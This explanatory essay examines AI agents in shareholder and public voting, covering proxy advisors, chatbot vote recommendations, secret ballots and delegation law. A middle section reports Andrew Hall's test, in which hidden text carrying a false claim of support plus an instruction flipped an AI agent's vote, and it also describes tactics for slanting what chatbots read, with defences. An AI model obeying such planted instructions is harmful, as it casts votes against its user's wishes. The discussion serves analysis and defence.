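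The claim that the results caused the difference also depends on the votes being close. A proposal that gets 50.5% is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so chance largely decides which passes. If the system advised voting for both, and shares in the company whose proposal passed then did better, the likely explanation is the vote result rather than some difference between the companies.

Comparing companies that narrowly won a vote with companies that narrowly lost one is unreliable if boards can change the result of a close vote. Boards often see proxies arrive before the meeting and can ask large shareholders for a few more votes. If well-run companies are better at this, the narrow winners will tend to be better run than the narrow losers.

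The finding is also about the results of votes. A fund that followed the system's advice wouldn't earn an extra percentage point, because its ballots would rarely change a result. It also doesn't apply to the many proposals that pass or fail by a wide margin.

A three-day return measures what investors expect from a vote, and investors can be wrong. Bakker and colleagues therefore also looked at the companies a year later. Sales, profit margins and labour productivity had grown faster at companies where the result matched the advice, which makes it less likely that the market was mistaken.

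The system also did better than ISS and Glass Lewis, whose advice brought no such gain in returns. This comparison is weaker because ISS no longer sells its recommendations to academics and Glass Lewis never did, so the researchers used ones that Zytnick had inferred from how institutions voted. Errors in those inferences would tend to hide any benefit from the real advice.

They also found that the results of close votes matched the system's advice only 53% of the time. If chance decides close votes, the results should match almost anyone's advice about half the time, so this isn't strong evidence that shareholders choose badly.

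The system was more likely than the proxy advisors to oppose environmental and social proposals. Lee and Souther, using their own model, found useful warnings in some of these proposals. Both findings can be right, because a company may have a real pollution problem even if the proposal about it would not raise the share price. Bakker and colleagues accept that shareholders may care about things other than value, and offer the advice as a way to measure what those goals cost. An investor who would give up some profit for cleaner air has good reason to ignore the advice.

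### Four chatbots on past proxy fights

Small investors and most smaller institutions will probably use ordinary chatbots. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on proxy fights from 2023 to 2025. In a proxy fight, an activist investor runs rival candidates for a company's board. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, by Estin, Capuano and Fallati, reports how the chatbots would have voted.

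| | Share of contests favouring the company |
|---|---|
| Actual results | 59% |
| ISS | 56% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% |
| Perplexity | 41% |
| Average of the four chatbots | 37% |
| Gemini | 23% |

In the other contests, the chatbots backed some or all of the activist's candidates. If 37% is a simple average, ChatGPT and Claude must have been close to Perplexity's 41%, making Gemini the outlier.

Kekst has an interest in this result, since a company that thinks chatbots' answers go against it may want help with its communications. The contests were over, so the chatbots could have found out online who won. That would probably have moved their answers towards the real results, so the gap might be wider in a live contest.

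The answers were also unstable. When the consultants repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, a single chatbot changed its vote at least once in 38% of the contests. This is a serious flaw for an individual investor, but asking several times and taking the majority answer helps. If a chatbot backs the company in 80% of runs, the majority of five runs will back it 94% of the time. Repeating the question won't correct a consistent lean towards activists, though.

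The instability does some good for the election as a whole. If 1,000 shareholders with equal stakes each follow the advice of a chatbot that backs the activist in 60% of runs, their votes split roughly 600 to 400. A perfectly consistent chatbot would send all 1,000 votes the same way. Developers who make their models more consistent will therefore give each investor a more reliable adviser, but also make its users more likely to vote as a block.

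The chatbots' most common reason for a vote, given in well over half of the responses, was that ISS or Glass Lewis had recommended it. They can't have simply copied the advisors, because they backed companies much less often than the advisors did. Still, they relied partly on research that other investors had paid for, and some of it will disappear when Glass Lewis stops issuing its standard recommendations in 2027. If more advice becomes private, chatbots will have less of it to use when judging contests.

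### AI representatives for fund investors

JPMorgan's system and the proxy advisors serve investment managers, while Fulay and colleagues want AI to represent the investors whose money is being managed. In their scheme, described in the first section, a fund adds up investors' estimated probabilities of supporting a proposal, weighting each by the investor's share of the money. The fund can then split its votes in the same proportions or cast them all with the majority.

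Rounding the probabilities before adding them up can reverse the fund's vote. Suppose three investors have put in $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, and the model estimates their probabilities of supporting a proposal at 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. Weighted by investment, estimated support is 59%. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, the largest investor counts as a no and support falls to 40%. A fund that votes with the majority would then oppose the proposal instead of supporting it.

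No one has tested the method with real fund investors. Fulay and colleagues suggest collecting investors' votes on existing proposals and checking whether the model can predict them, either from a prompt or after further training on people's past choices. Studies they cite found that models could predict people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes. But most small investors have never voted on a shareholder proposal, so the model would have to rely on interviews or questionnaires. A fair test would also compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone agrees with the board.

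Even if a test succeeded, the model might be less accurate for some groups of investors than others, and investors might not spend the time needed to explain their views. The proposal's more ambitious version, in which the model votes as the investor would after careful study, cannot be checked against real votes.

Luigi Zingales and colleagues have suggested a human alternative, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors meet, discuss the trade-offs and write voting guidelines for the fund. Those investors could change one another's minds, but everyone else's individual views would not be considered. Fulay and colleagues think the two approaches could complement each other. They worry that powerful companies could capture such an assembly, whereas they call AI representatives "incorruptible". Although a model can't take a bribe, other people can still get it to vote against its user's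 wishes.

### How Hall changed an agent's vote

In an experiment described in Free Systems, the political scientist Andrew Hall worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down a personal philosophy of corporate governance, which included a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. The agent then had to vote on a deliberately difficult test case, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI systems. It voted against the proposal, for the same reasons Hall would have given.

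Hall then added a message that the agent could read but a person viewing the page could not see. It contained a false claim that large investors and both main proxy advisors supported the proposal, and an instruction to vote for it. The agent switched its vote. Hall says that finding the attack took about ten minutes and that advanced models often, but not always, recognize such messages.

A second agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, followed a summary of ISS's principles. In Hall's test on 35 real shareholder proposals, its votes matched ISS's more than 90% of the time with the right prompt. That is far above Lee and Souther's 75%, but the sample is small, and Hall seems to have adjusted the prompt using the same proposals, which would make the match rate higher than on new ones. Small changes to the prompt's wording, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability",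 noticeably changed the result. So a firm that builds its own voting AI to avoid the proxy advisors' opinions still has to choose whose opinions go into the prompt.

The agent given ISS-style principles was harder to sway than one without them. Hall still reversed its vote on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes by adding a visible section to the proposal claiming that major investors considered the issue a priority. Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

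These examples don't show how often such attacks succeed. The chatbots in Kekst's test often changed their votes without any attack, so a careful study would run the original and altered texts many times each. If an agent opposes the original in nine runs out of ten and the altered version in three out of ten, the change probably mattered. If it opposes the original in only six runs out of ten, a single reversal is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Both of Hall's models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the trial shows that the weakness existed but not how common it is now.

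### Writing for machine readers

Hiding messages to AI systems in official documents is risky, because American rules prohibit false statements in voting materials and anyone who inspects the file can find the message. Legal methods may be more effective, such as putting the strongest claim where a summary will include it or describing a proposal in terms that models tend to favour.

Companies and activists already get advice on how to sway the chatbots that advise shareholders. Estin and colleagues found that press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, while leading news outlets made up only 6%. The chatbots often cited automated financial websites that reprint or shorten press releases, but almost never cited the long slide presentations that both sides prepare for investors and proxy advisors. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies should issue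 more releases during a contest to "flood the zone".

Reprinted press releases could mislead a chatbot even if every release is accurate. Ten websites that reprint one press release look like ten sources, but they contain no more evidence than the original. A human reader would probably notice the repeated wording, but a chatbot that counts sources may mistake the copies for wide agreement.

Authors can also test dozens of drafts on popular chatbots, and nobody else will see the ones they discard. Even a modest gain from this testing would matter. In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, agents that voted all 40 retail shares would cast 46% of the votes. If better wording changed one in five of those votes, support for the proposal would move by about nine percentage points without the author having to persuade any shareholders. That is close to the lower estimates of ISS's influence.

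Boards have an advantage in swaying AI agents, because a shareholder's proposal and supporting statement together can't exceed 500 words, while the board's reply has no such limit. *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (Atkins, 2026) discusses an SEC plan to abolish the federal rule that makes companies include qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. If the rule is abolished, boards may write an even larger share of what agents read.

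Online organisations whose members vote with tokens could be more exposed than companies to attempts to sway AI advisers. Where people can submit proposals under a pseudonym, the threat of legal action for a false statement deters very few of them. Hall mentions that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for these organisations.

### Defences

Hidden text is the easiest part to deal with, because an agent can work from an image of the page or from a copy stripped of everything a person wouldn't see. Neither method protects against false or slanted claims in the visible text.

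Hall recommends giving the agent detailed instructions to focus on what a proposal would require the company to do, and to give little weight to claims about who supports it. In the Microsoft case, such instructions would have directed the agent to examine what the report had to contain and what it would cost. The ISS-style agent was harder to sway, which suggests that such instructions help.

An agent that ignores all claims of support will also ignore true ones that are useful. An investor with little time may reasonably want to know that a pension fund they trust backs a proposal. The agent could check such claims, but proxy advisors such as ISS sell their recommendations to clients, so an ordinary investor's agent may have no reliable way to find out what they advised. A sensible rule would be to count support only when the agent has found it in a source that the proposal's author doesn't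 control.

Hall also wants AI companies to warn users when a small change in wording would change the recommendation. To check for this, an agent could rewrite each proposal several times in neutral language and decide how it would vote on each version. If the decisions match, the wording probably didn't determine them; otherwise, the agent can show its user the competing arguments. This would catch slanted phrasing, but not a false claim repeated in every version.

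Hall finally recommends treating AI as one adviser among several and not letting it vote alone. A large asset manager can pay people to do the checking, and the SEC expects it to. A small investor with shares in ten companies would have to read roughly 93 ballot items, which is the work the agent was supposed to save them. The agent could cut this to a handful by asking for a decision only when its votes differ between runs or rewrites, or when a vote depends on a claim it couldn't confirm.

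## Secret ballots, vote buying and the duty to decide for oneself

To check an agent's work, a voter needs a record of its instructions and the votes it cast. In a public election, the voter could also use that record to prove to someone else how they voted, which the secret ballot is meant to prevent.

### Why ballots became secret

In much of nineteenth-century America, the parties supplied the ballot papers, often in distinctive colours, so a party worker who had paid for a vote could follow the voter and see which paper they used. *From Open to Secret Ballot* (Aidt and Jensen, 2015) cites an 1892 estimate that 16% of Connecticut's voters were for sale, at prices from $2 to $20. Employers and landlords could also watch, and punish people who voted against their wishes.

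A secret ballot undermines vote buying because the buyer can't tell how the seller voted. In the 100-voter plurality election, A leads C by 40 to 35. If votes were visible, a rich backer of C could win by paying six of B's supporters $20 each, or $120 in total. With a secret ballot, all six could take the money and still vote for B. Likewise, an employer who threatens to fire them unless they vote for C can't tell whether they complied.

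The Australian colony of Victoria introduced secret voting in 1856, with government ballot papers that listed every candidate. Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt this "Australian ballot" statewide in 1888, and South Carolina was the last, in 1950. Aidt and Jensen find that the secret ballot reduced turnout in elections for governor by about 5.6 percentage points, and that the drop was smaller in states with higher incomes. They argue that some people had been voting for the money, and that richer voters had already become too expensive to buy.

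*Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* attributes the drop in turnout mainly to the design of the new ballots. Turnout fell in states that adopted "office bloc" ballots, which group candidates by office instead of by party and so take longer to fill in. Secrecy and the new designs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. If the design caused the drop, an agent that explains the ballot could help voters deterred by such ballots without learning how they finally vote.

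### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Cryptographers who design online elections distinguish two kinds of protection. A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to. It is coercion-resistant if voters can also pretend to obey someone's orders while voting as they like, without that person knowing. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) describes receipt-freeness as a defence against passive attackers, and coercion resistance as one against attackers who give orders during voting.

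Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2013), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, describe three attacks that can succeed even when voters have no receipts:

- **Forced abstention:** the attacker orders people not to vote, then checks the list of who did.
- **Randomization:** the attacker makes people submit random ballots. In a heavily Democratic district, this would help the Republicans even if nobody knew what each ballot said.
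- **Simulation:** the attacker takes people's secret voting keys and votes in their place.

An agent with a standing instruction acts much like the attacker in a simulation attack, except that the voter has agreed to it. Anyone who takes over the agent, or forces the voter to install a different one, can control every vote until the voter withdraws the instruction.

Published results can also act as receipts. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their system because an attacker could tell each voter to write in a particular random string and then look for it in the results. Long rankings allow a similar trick. In a race with ten candidates, a buyer can tell each seller to rank the buyer's candidate first and the other nine in an order unique to that seller. There are 362,880 possible orders, so if officials publish the complete rankings, the buyer can easily find each seller's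 ballot. A person might make mistakes copying a long list, which an agent would easily avoid.

### What an agent's log can prove

How much a log proves depends on how much the voter delegated. A transcript in which ChatGPT recommends a vote is weak evidence that the user cast it, because the user could have ignored the advice. But if the agent cast the vote, its log is close to a receipt for that vote. A vote buyer could ask thousands of people for their logs and check them with software in minutes.

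A log that the provider can't falsify lets the voter check how the agent voted, but if the voter can't falsify it either, it also gives a vote buyer reliable proof. A record digitally signed by the election office would have this problem. If only the voter could convincingly fake the log, the voter could still trust it and a buyer couldn't. But it would be useless as evidence in a dispute, because a voter who complained that the agent had voted wrongly could have faked it.

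Others may be able to learn how someone voted without asking them. An employer that pays for its workers' AI accounts may be able to read their conversations, and the agent's provider may hold the records of millions of voters.

### Checking the agent without creating a receipt

One partial solution is an encrypted receipt, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in 2004 (Ali and Murray, 2016, *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*). The voter can check that the encrypted ballot is in the count, but nobody else, including a vote buyer, can see which candidate it supports.

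Encrypting a ballot uses random numbers, and anyone who keeps them may be able to prove which vote the ballot contains. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) gives an example of a system with this weakness. To prevent this, an agent that encrypts its voter's ballot would have to destroy the numbers, leaving the voter unsure whether it encrypted the right vote.

Another cryptographer, Josh Benaloh, devised a test for this. The agent encrypts the ballot before the voter says whether to cast it or open it. If the voter opens it, the agent reveals the random numbers it used, a second device checks the contents, and the voter discards that ballot and starts again. If voters open one ballot in ten at random, an agent that tries to change 100 votes has about one chance in 38,000 of escaping detection. Cast ballots stay secret. The test works well for a draft ballot that the voter approves, but not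 for a standing instruction, because no voter is there to open a ballot.

Juels and colleagues rely on fake credentials instead. Each voter receives a secret code when registering, and every ballot contains an encrypted code. Officials shuffle the ballots and check the codes against the official list without learning whose they are. A voter under pressure hands over a fake code and later votes with the real one. Officials discard the ballot with the fake code, but the coercer can't tell. An employee whose employer insists on a particular agent could give that agent the fake code and give the real one to an agent the employee chooses.

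In the system Juels and colleagues designed, the work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so 10,000 voters require 100 times as much work as 1,000. They considered it practical only for small elections. The system also can't help someone who is constantly watched. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that remote voting relies on the assumption that voters get some time alone with the system.

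*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a simpler defence against coercion, which Estonia uses. Internet voters can vote again, and only the last ballot counts, so someone whose boss watches them vote at noon can change the vote at home. Agents make this less reliable, because a coercer's agent could recast the voter's ballot a second before the deadline.

Other systems hide who delegated to whom. *Kite* (Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues, 2025) presents one for online organisations. The public record shows only that a member delegated a vote, and even the delegate doesn't learn who delegated to them. Delegating takes 7 to 167 seconds on an ordinary computer, depending on the level of privacy. This secrecy suits a delegate who votes the same way for everyone, but a personal agent has to know its voter's views.

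*Resilient Liquid Democracy* objects that when delegations stay hidden permanently, nobody can audit how the system handled them. But if they become public after the vote, a vote buyer can wait and check them before paying.

According to Rodrigues (2026), Vitalik Buterin's plan for personal agents in online organisations includes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could keep an agent's vote secret while showing that the agent followed its instructions. But if the voter can also prove what the instructions were, the two proofs together serve as a receipt showing how the agent voted.

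### Who may cast another person's vote

Secrecy matters less in shareholder voting, and American mutual funds must publish their votes. The law also gives shareholders much more freedom to delegate. Courts once treated proxy voting by shareholders as an unlawful delegation of authority, but every American state now allows it, according to *Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting*. The shareholder can dictate each vote or leave the decision to the proxy holder, who must act in the shareholder's interest.

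Section 212 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, lets a proxy last three years unless it specifies a longer period. Shareholders can normally revoke a proxy at any time. The main exception is a proxy that states it is irrevocable and is held by someone with a legal interest that justifies this, such as a claim on the shares. An AI agent can fill in the shareholder's proxy form without becoming the proxy holder, and the people named on the form then cast the votes.

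British voters can appoint a proxy in public elections only for particular reasons, such as being away on polling day or having a disability. Under the government's guidance, *How to vote*, the proxy must be a registered voter, which rules out software. Voters are also told to say which candidate they want, so the proxy is supposed to carry out a decision rather than make one. Because the ballot is secret, the voter can't check how the proxy voted and has to trust them.

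UK law also limits the damage a dishonest proxy can do. Under the *Elections Act 2022* (2022), one person can vote as proxy for at most four others in parliamentary and English local elections, and only two of them can be ordinary domestic voters. The others must be registered as overseas voters or through a special declaration for groups such as the armed forces. Exceeding the limit is a crime. The older rule, in the *Representation of the People Act 2000* (2000), set the limit at two voters, not counting close relatives. A similar limit on AI providers would prevent any one of them from casting votes for a large part of the public.

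In the United States, section 208 of the Voting Rights Act lets voters who need help because they are blind, disabled or unable to read or write choose "a person" to assist them. The text, in govinfo's *Voting and Elections*, excludes the voter's employer and union, and people acting for them. Those exclusions would make little sense if an employer could supply the voter's AI agent. The section gives a right to help with voting and is hard to read as letting an agent choose the candidate.

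### The case for delegated voting in public elections

In *Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting* (*Columbia Law Review* Online, 2016), Andrew Tutt argues that American states should allow much more delegation. His simplest proposal is a default party vote for anyone who doesn't turn up, and his most ambitious would let people appoint any delegate they like.

Tutt argues that delegation would raise turnout and give more votes to people who have a reason to study the candidates. It would also make last-minute advertising less effective, because a campaign would have to persuade people to change a standing choice. Several American colonies allowed proxy voting, so the idea isn't new.

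The law could require delegates to act in the voter's interest, and voters could dismiss disloyal ones. Delegations could expire unless the voter renewed them, since old ones might no longer match the voter's views. Tutt adds that counting a slightly outdated preference may be no worse than counting none.

Tutt's answer on vote buying is weaker. Tutt argues that phone cameras already let people prove how they voted, and that buying enough votes to change a result would attract attention. But someone who photographs a marked ballot can often ask for a replacement before voting, so the photo doesn't prove how they voted. Agents' logs would also make it much easier for buyers to check large numbers of votes.

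The essay then considers whether the US Constitution would allow delegated voting.

| Objection | Tutt's reply |
|---|---|
| Voting is a public trust that people must exercise themselves | People can delegate other serious decisions, including medical ones |
| Casting a ballot makes people deliberate | People who want to deliberate still can, and the rest could at least express a general preference |
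| Votes belong to the community, so individuals can't give them away | Representative government already depends on delegating political authority |
| Delegates would have more votes than other people, which violates equal protection | Each vote still belongs to the person who delegated it |
| Delegated votes would dilute everyone else's | Nobody has a right to benefit from other people's failure to vote |
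| States would no longer have the republican government that the Constitution guarantees | Choosing a delegate is itself a political judgement |

Tutt considers the first three objections the most serious, because they don't depend on the Constitution's text and it is hard to predict how courts would rule on them. The reply about equal protection would be harder to make for an AI delegate, because it relies partly on the delegate's duty to the voter, and software can't owe a legal duty. A law that allowed AI delegates would have to make the provider responsible.

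### Boards and committees

Shareholders can vote their own shares for almost any reason, but company directors decide on behalf of other people. Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". Delaware's courts have long held that directors can't vote by proxy. Some British companies let a director appoint an alternate, who normally takes on a director's responsibilities.

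Directors don't have to do all their own research. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects those who rely in good faith on reports from company officers, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. Because the section refers to persons, it is unclear whether an AI system could count as an expert. A director would probably be safer relying on an officer who had used AI and checked the result.

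Many committees have similar rules. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American organisations follow, says proxy voting is incompatible with a body whose members meet to deliberate. The US House of Representatives bans it in committees. During the pandemic, the House let members vote by proxy on the floor, but each proxy could act for at most ten colleagues and needed exact instructions from them for each vote.

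The case against proxies is stronger on a committee than in a large election because discussion can change the result. Suppose five people are choosing between two job applicants, X and Y. Before the meeting, three members' agents recommend X and two recommend Y. During the meeting, someone reports that X's former employer found faked results in X's work. If the agents already have firm instructions to vote that way, X still wins 3 to 2, but if they have only made recommendations, the members can reconsider.

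An agent can reasonably compare applicants with the agreed criteria, point out evidence that a member missed and argue against the member's first choice. But a member who approves a draft vote without reading it, or supports an applicant only because the agent did, has given up the decision, even if they raise their own hand to vote. Members should also tell each other which model they used, because three recommendations from one model are weaker evidence than three separate opinions.

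Secrecy matters less when members vote by a show of hands. A secret ballot gives members of a small committee very little protection. If five people vote 3 to 2, anyone who knows the result and has the logs of any four can work out how the fifth voted. If the vote is unanimous, the result alone shows how everyone voted.

### Whether delegation weakens political judgement

Critics argue that delegating votes makes people worse citizens even if their agents are faithful. The argument has four premises:

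1. People learn to judge political questions by having to decide them.
2. A voting agent takes over the deciding.
3. People who stop deciding become worse at it.
4. A democracy needs citizens who can judge these questions, even if their agents vote well.

Experiments on the first premise have had mixed results. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks paid some students in Quebec only if they voted, and found that these students learned little more about politics than the others. Victoria Shineman found that paying people to vote in a San Francisco city election made them better informed. Having to vote may encourage some people to learn, but not reliably.

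The second premise is clearly true of an agent that votes under a broad standing instruction, but less true of one that only gives advice. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours discussing the midterm ballot with ChatGPT, probably thought about his choices more than most people did. But Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports what its user already believes, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

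Little direct evidence supports the third premise. Fulay and colleagues warn that investors who rely too much on AI representatives could become less able to understand and decide on important questions, but don't test this. Most people vote only every year or two, so they have less practice to lose than a pilot who relies on autopilot.

Evidence from Australia is somewhat reassuring. After three decades of group voting tickets, most Senate voters still didn't follow their party's recommended order in 2016. But ranking a few parties is much easier than judging a tax proposal, so voters might still lose harder skills.

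The fourth premise is the hardest to dismiss, because voters have to instruct their agents and notice the agents' mistakes. Someone who no longer follows politics may not know that an agent has misread their views, or that the latest news would change those views. Citizens also need political judgement outside elections, for example to argue with a neighbour or decide whether to join a protest.

The usual reply is that most voters already rely on parties, endorsements and friends. Such shortcuts can work well. Arthur Lupia found that in a 1988 California election with five complicated ballot measures on insurance, voters who knew little about the details but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed ones. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk later found in simulated elections that shortcuts helped people who knew a lot about politics but could mislead those who knew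 little. The people most likely to need an agent may therefore be the least able to tell when its advice is bad.

Relying on an agent also differs from relying on a party, which makes its recommendation in public, where opponents and journalists can attack it. An agent can give each voter a different reason in private. Voters who follow a party still have to decide which party they trust, and they often discuss that decision with other people. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their AI representatives add up individual views and don't reproduce what happens when people deliberate together.

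An agent could encourage its voter to think, for example by asking them to decide the three most disputed items and presenting the best case on each side. An organisation could test whether this helps by randomly assigning members either such an agent or one that votes without asking, then comparing how well the two groups understand the organisation's decisions a year later. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.
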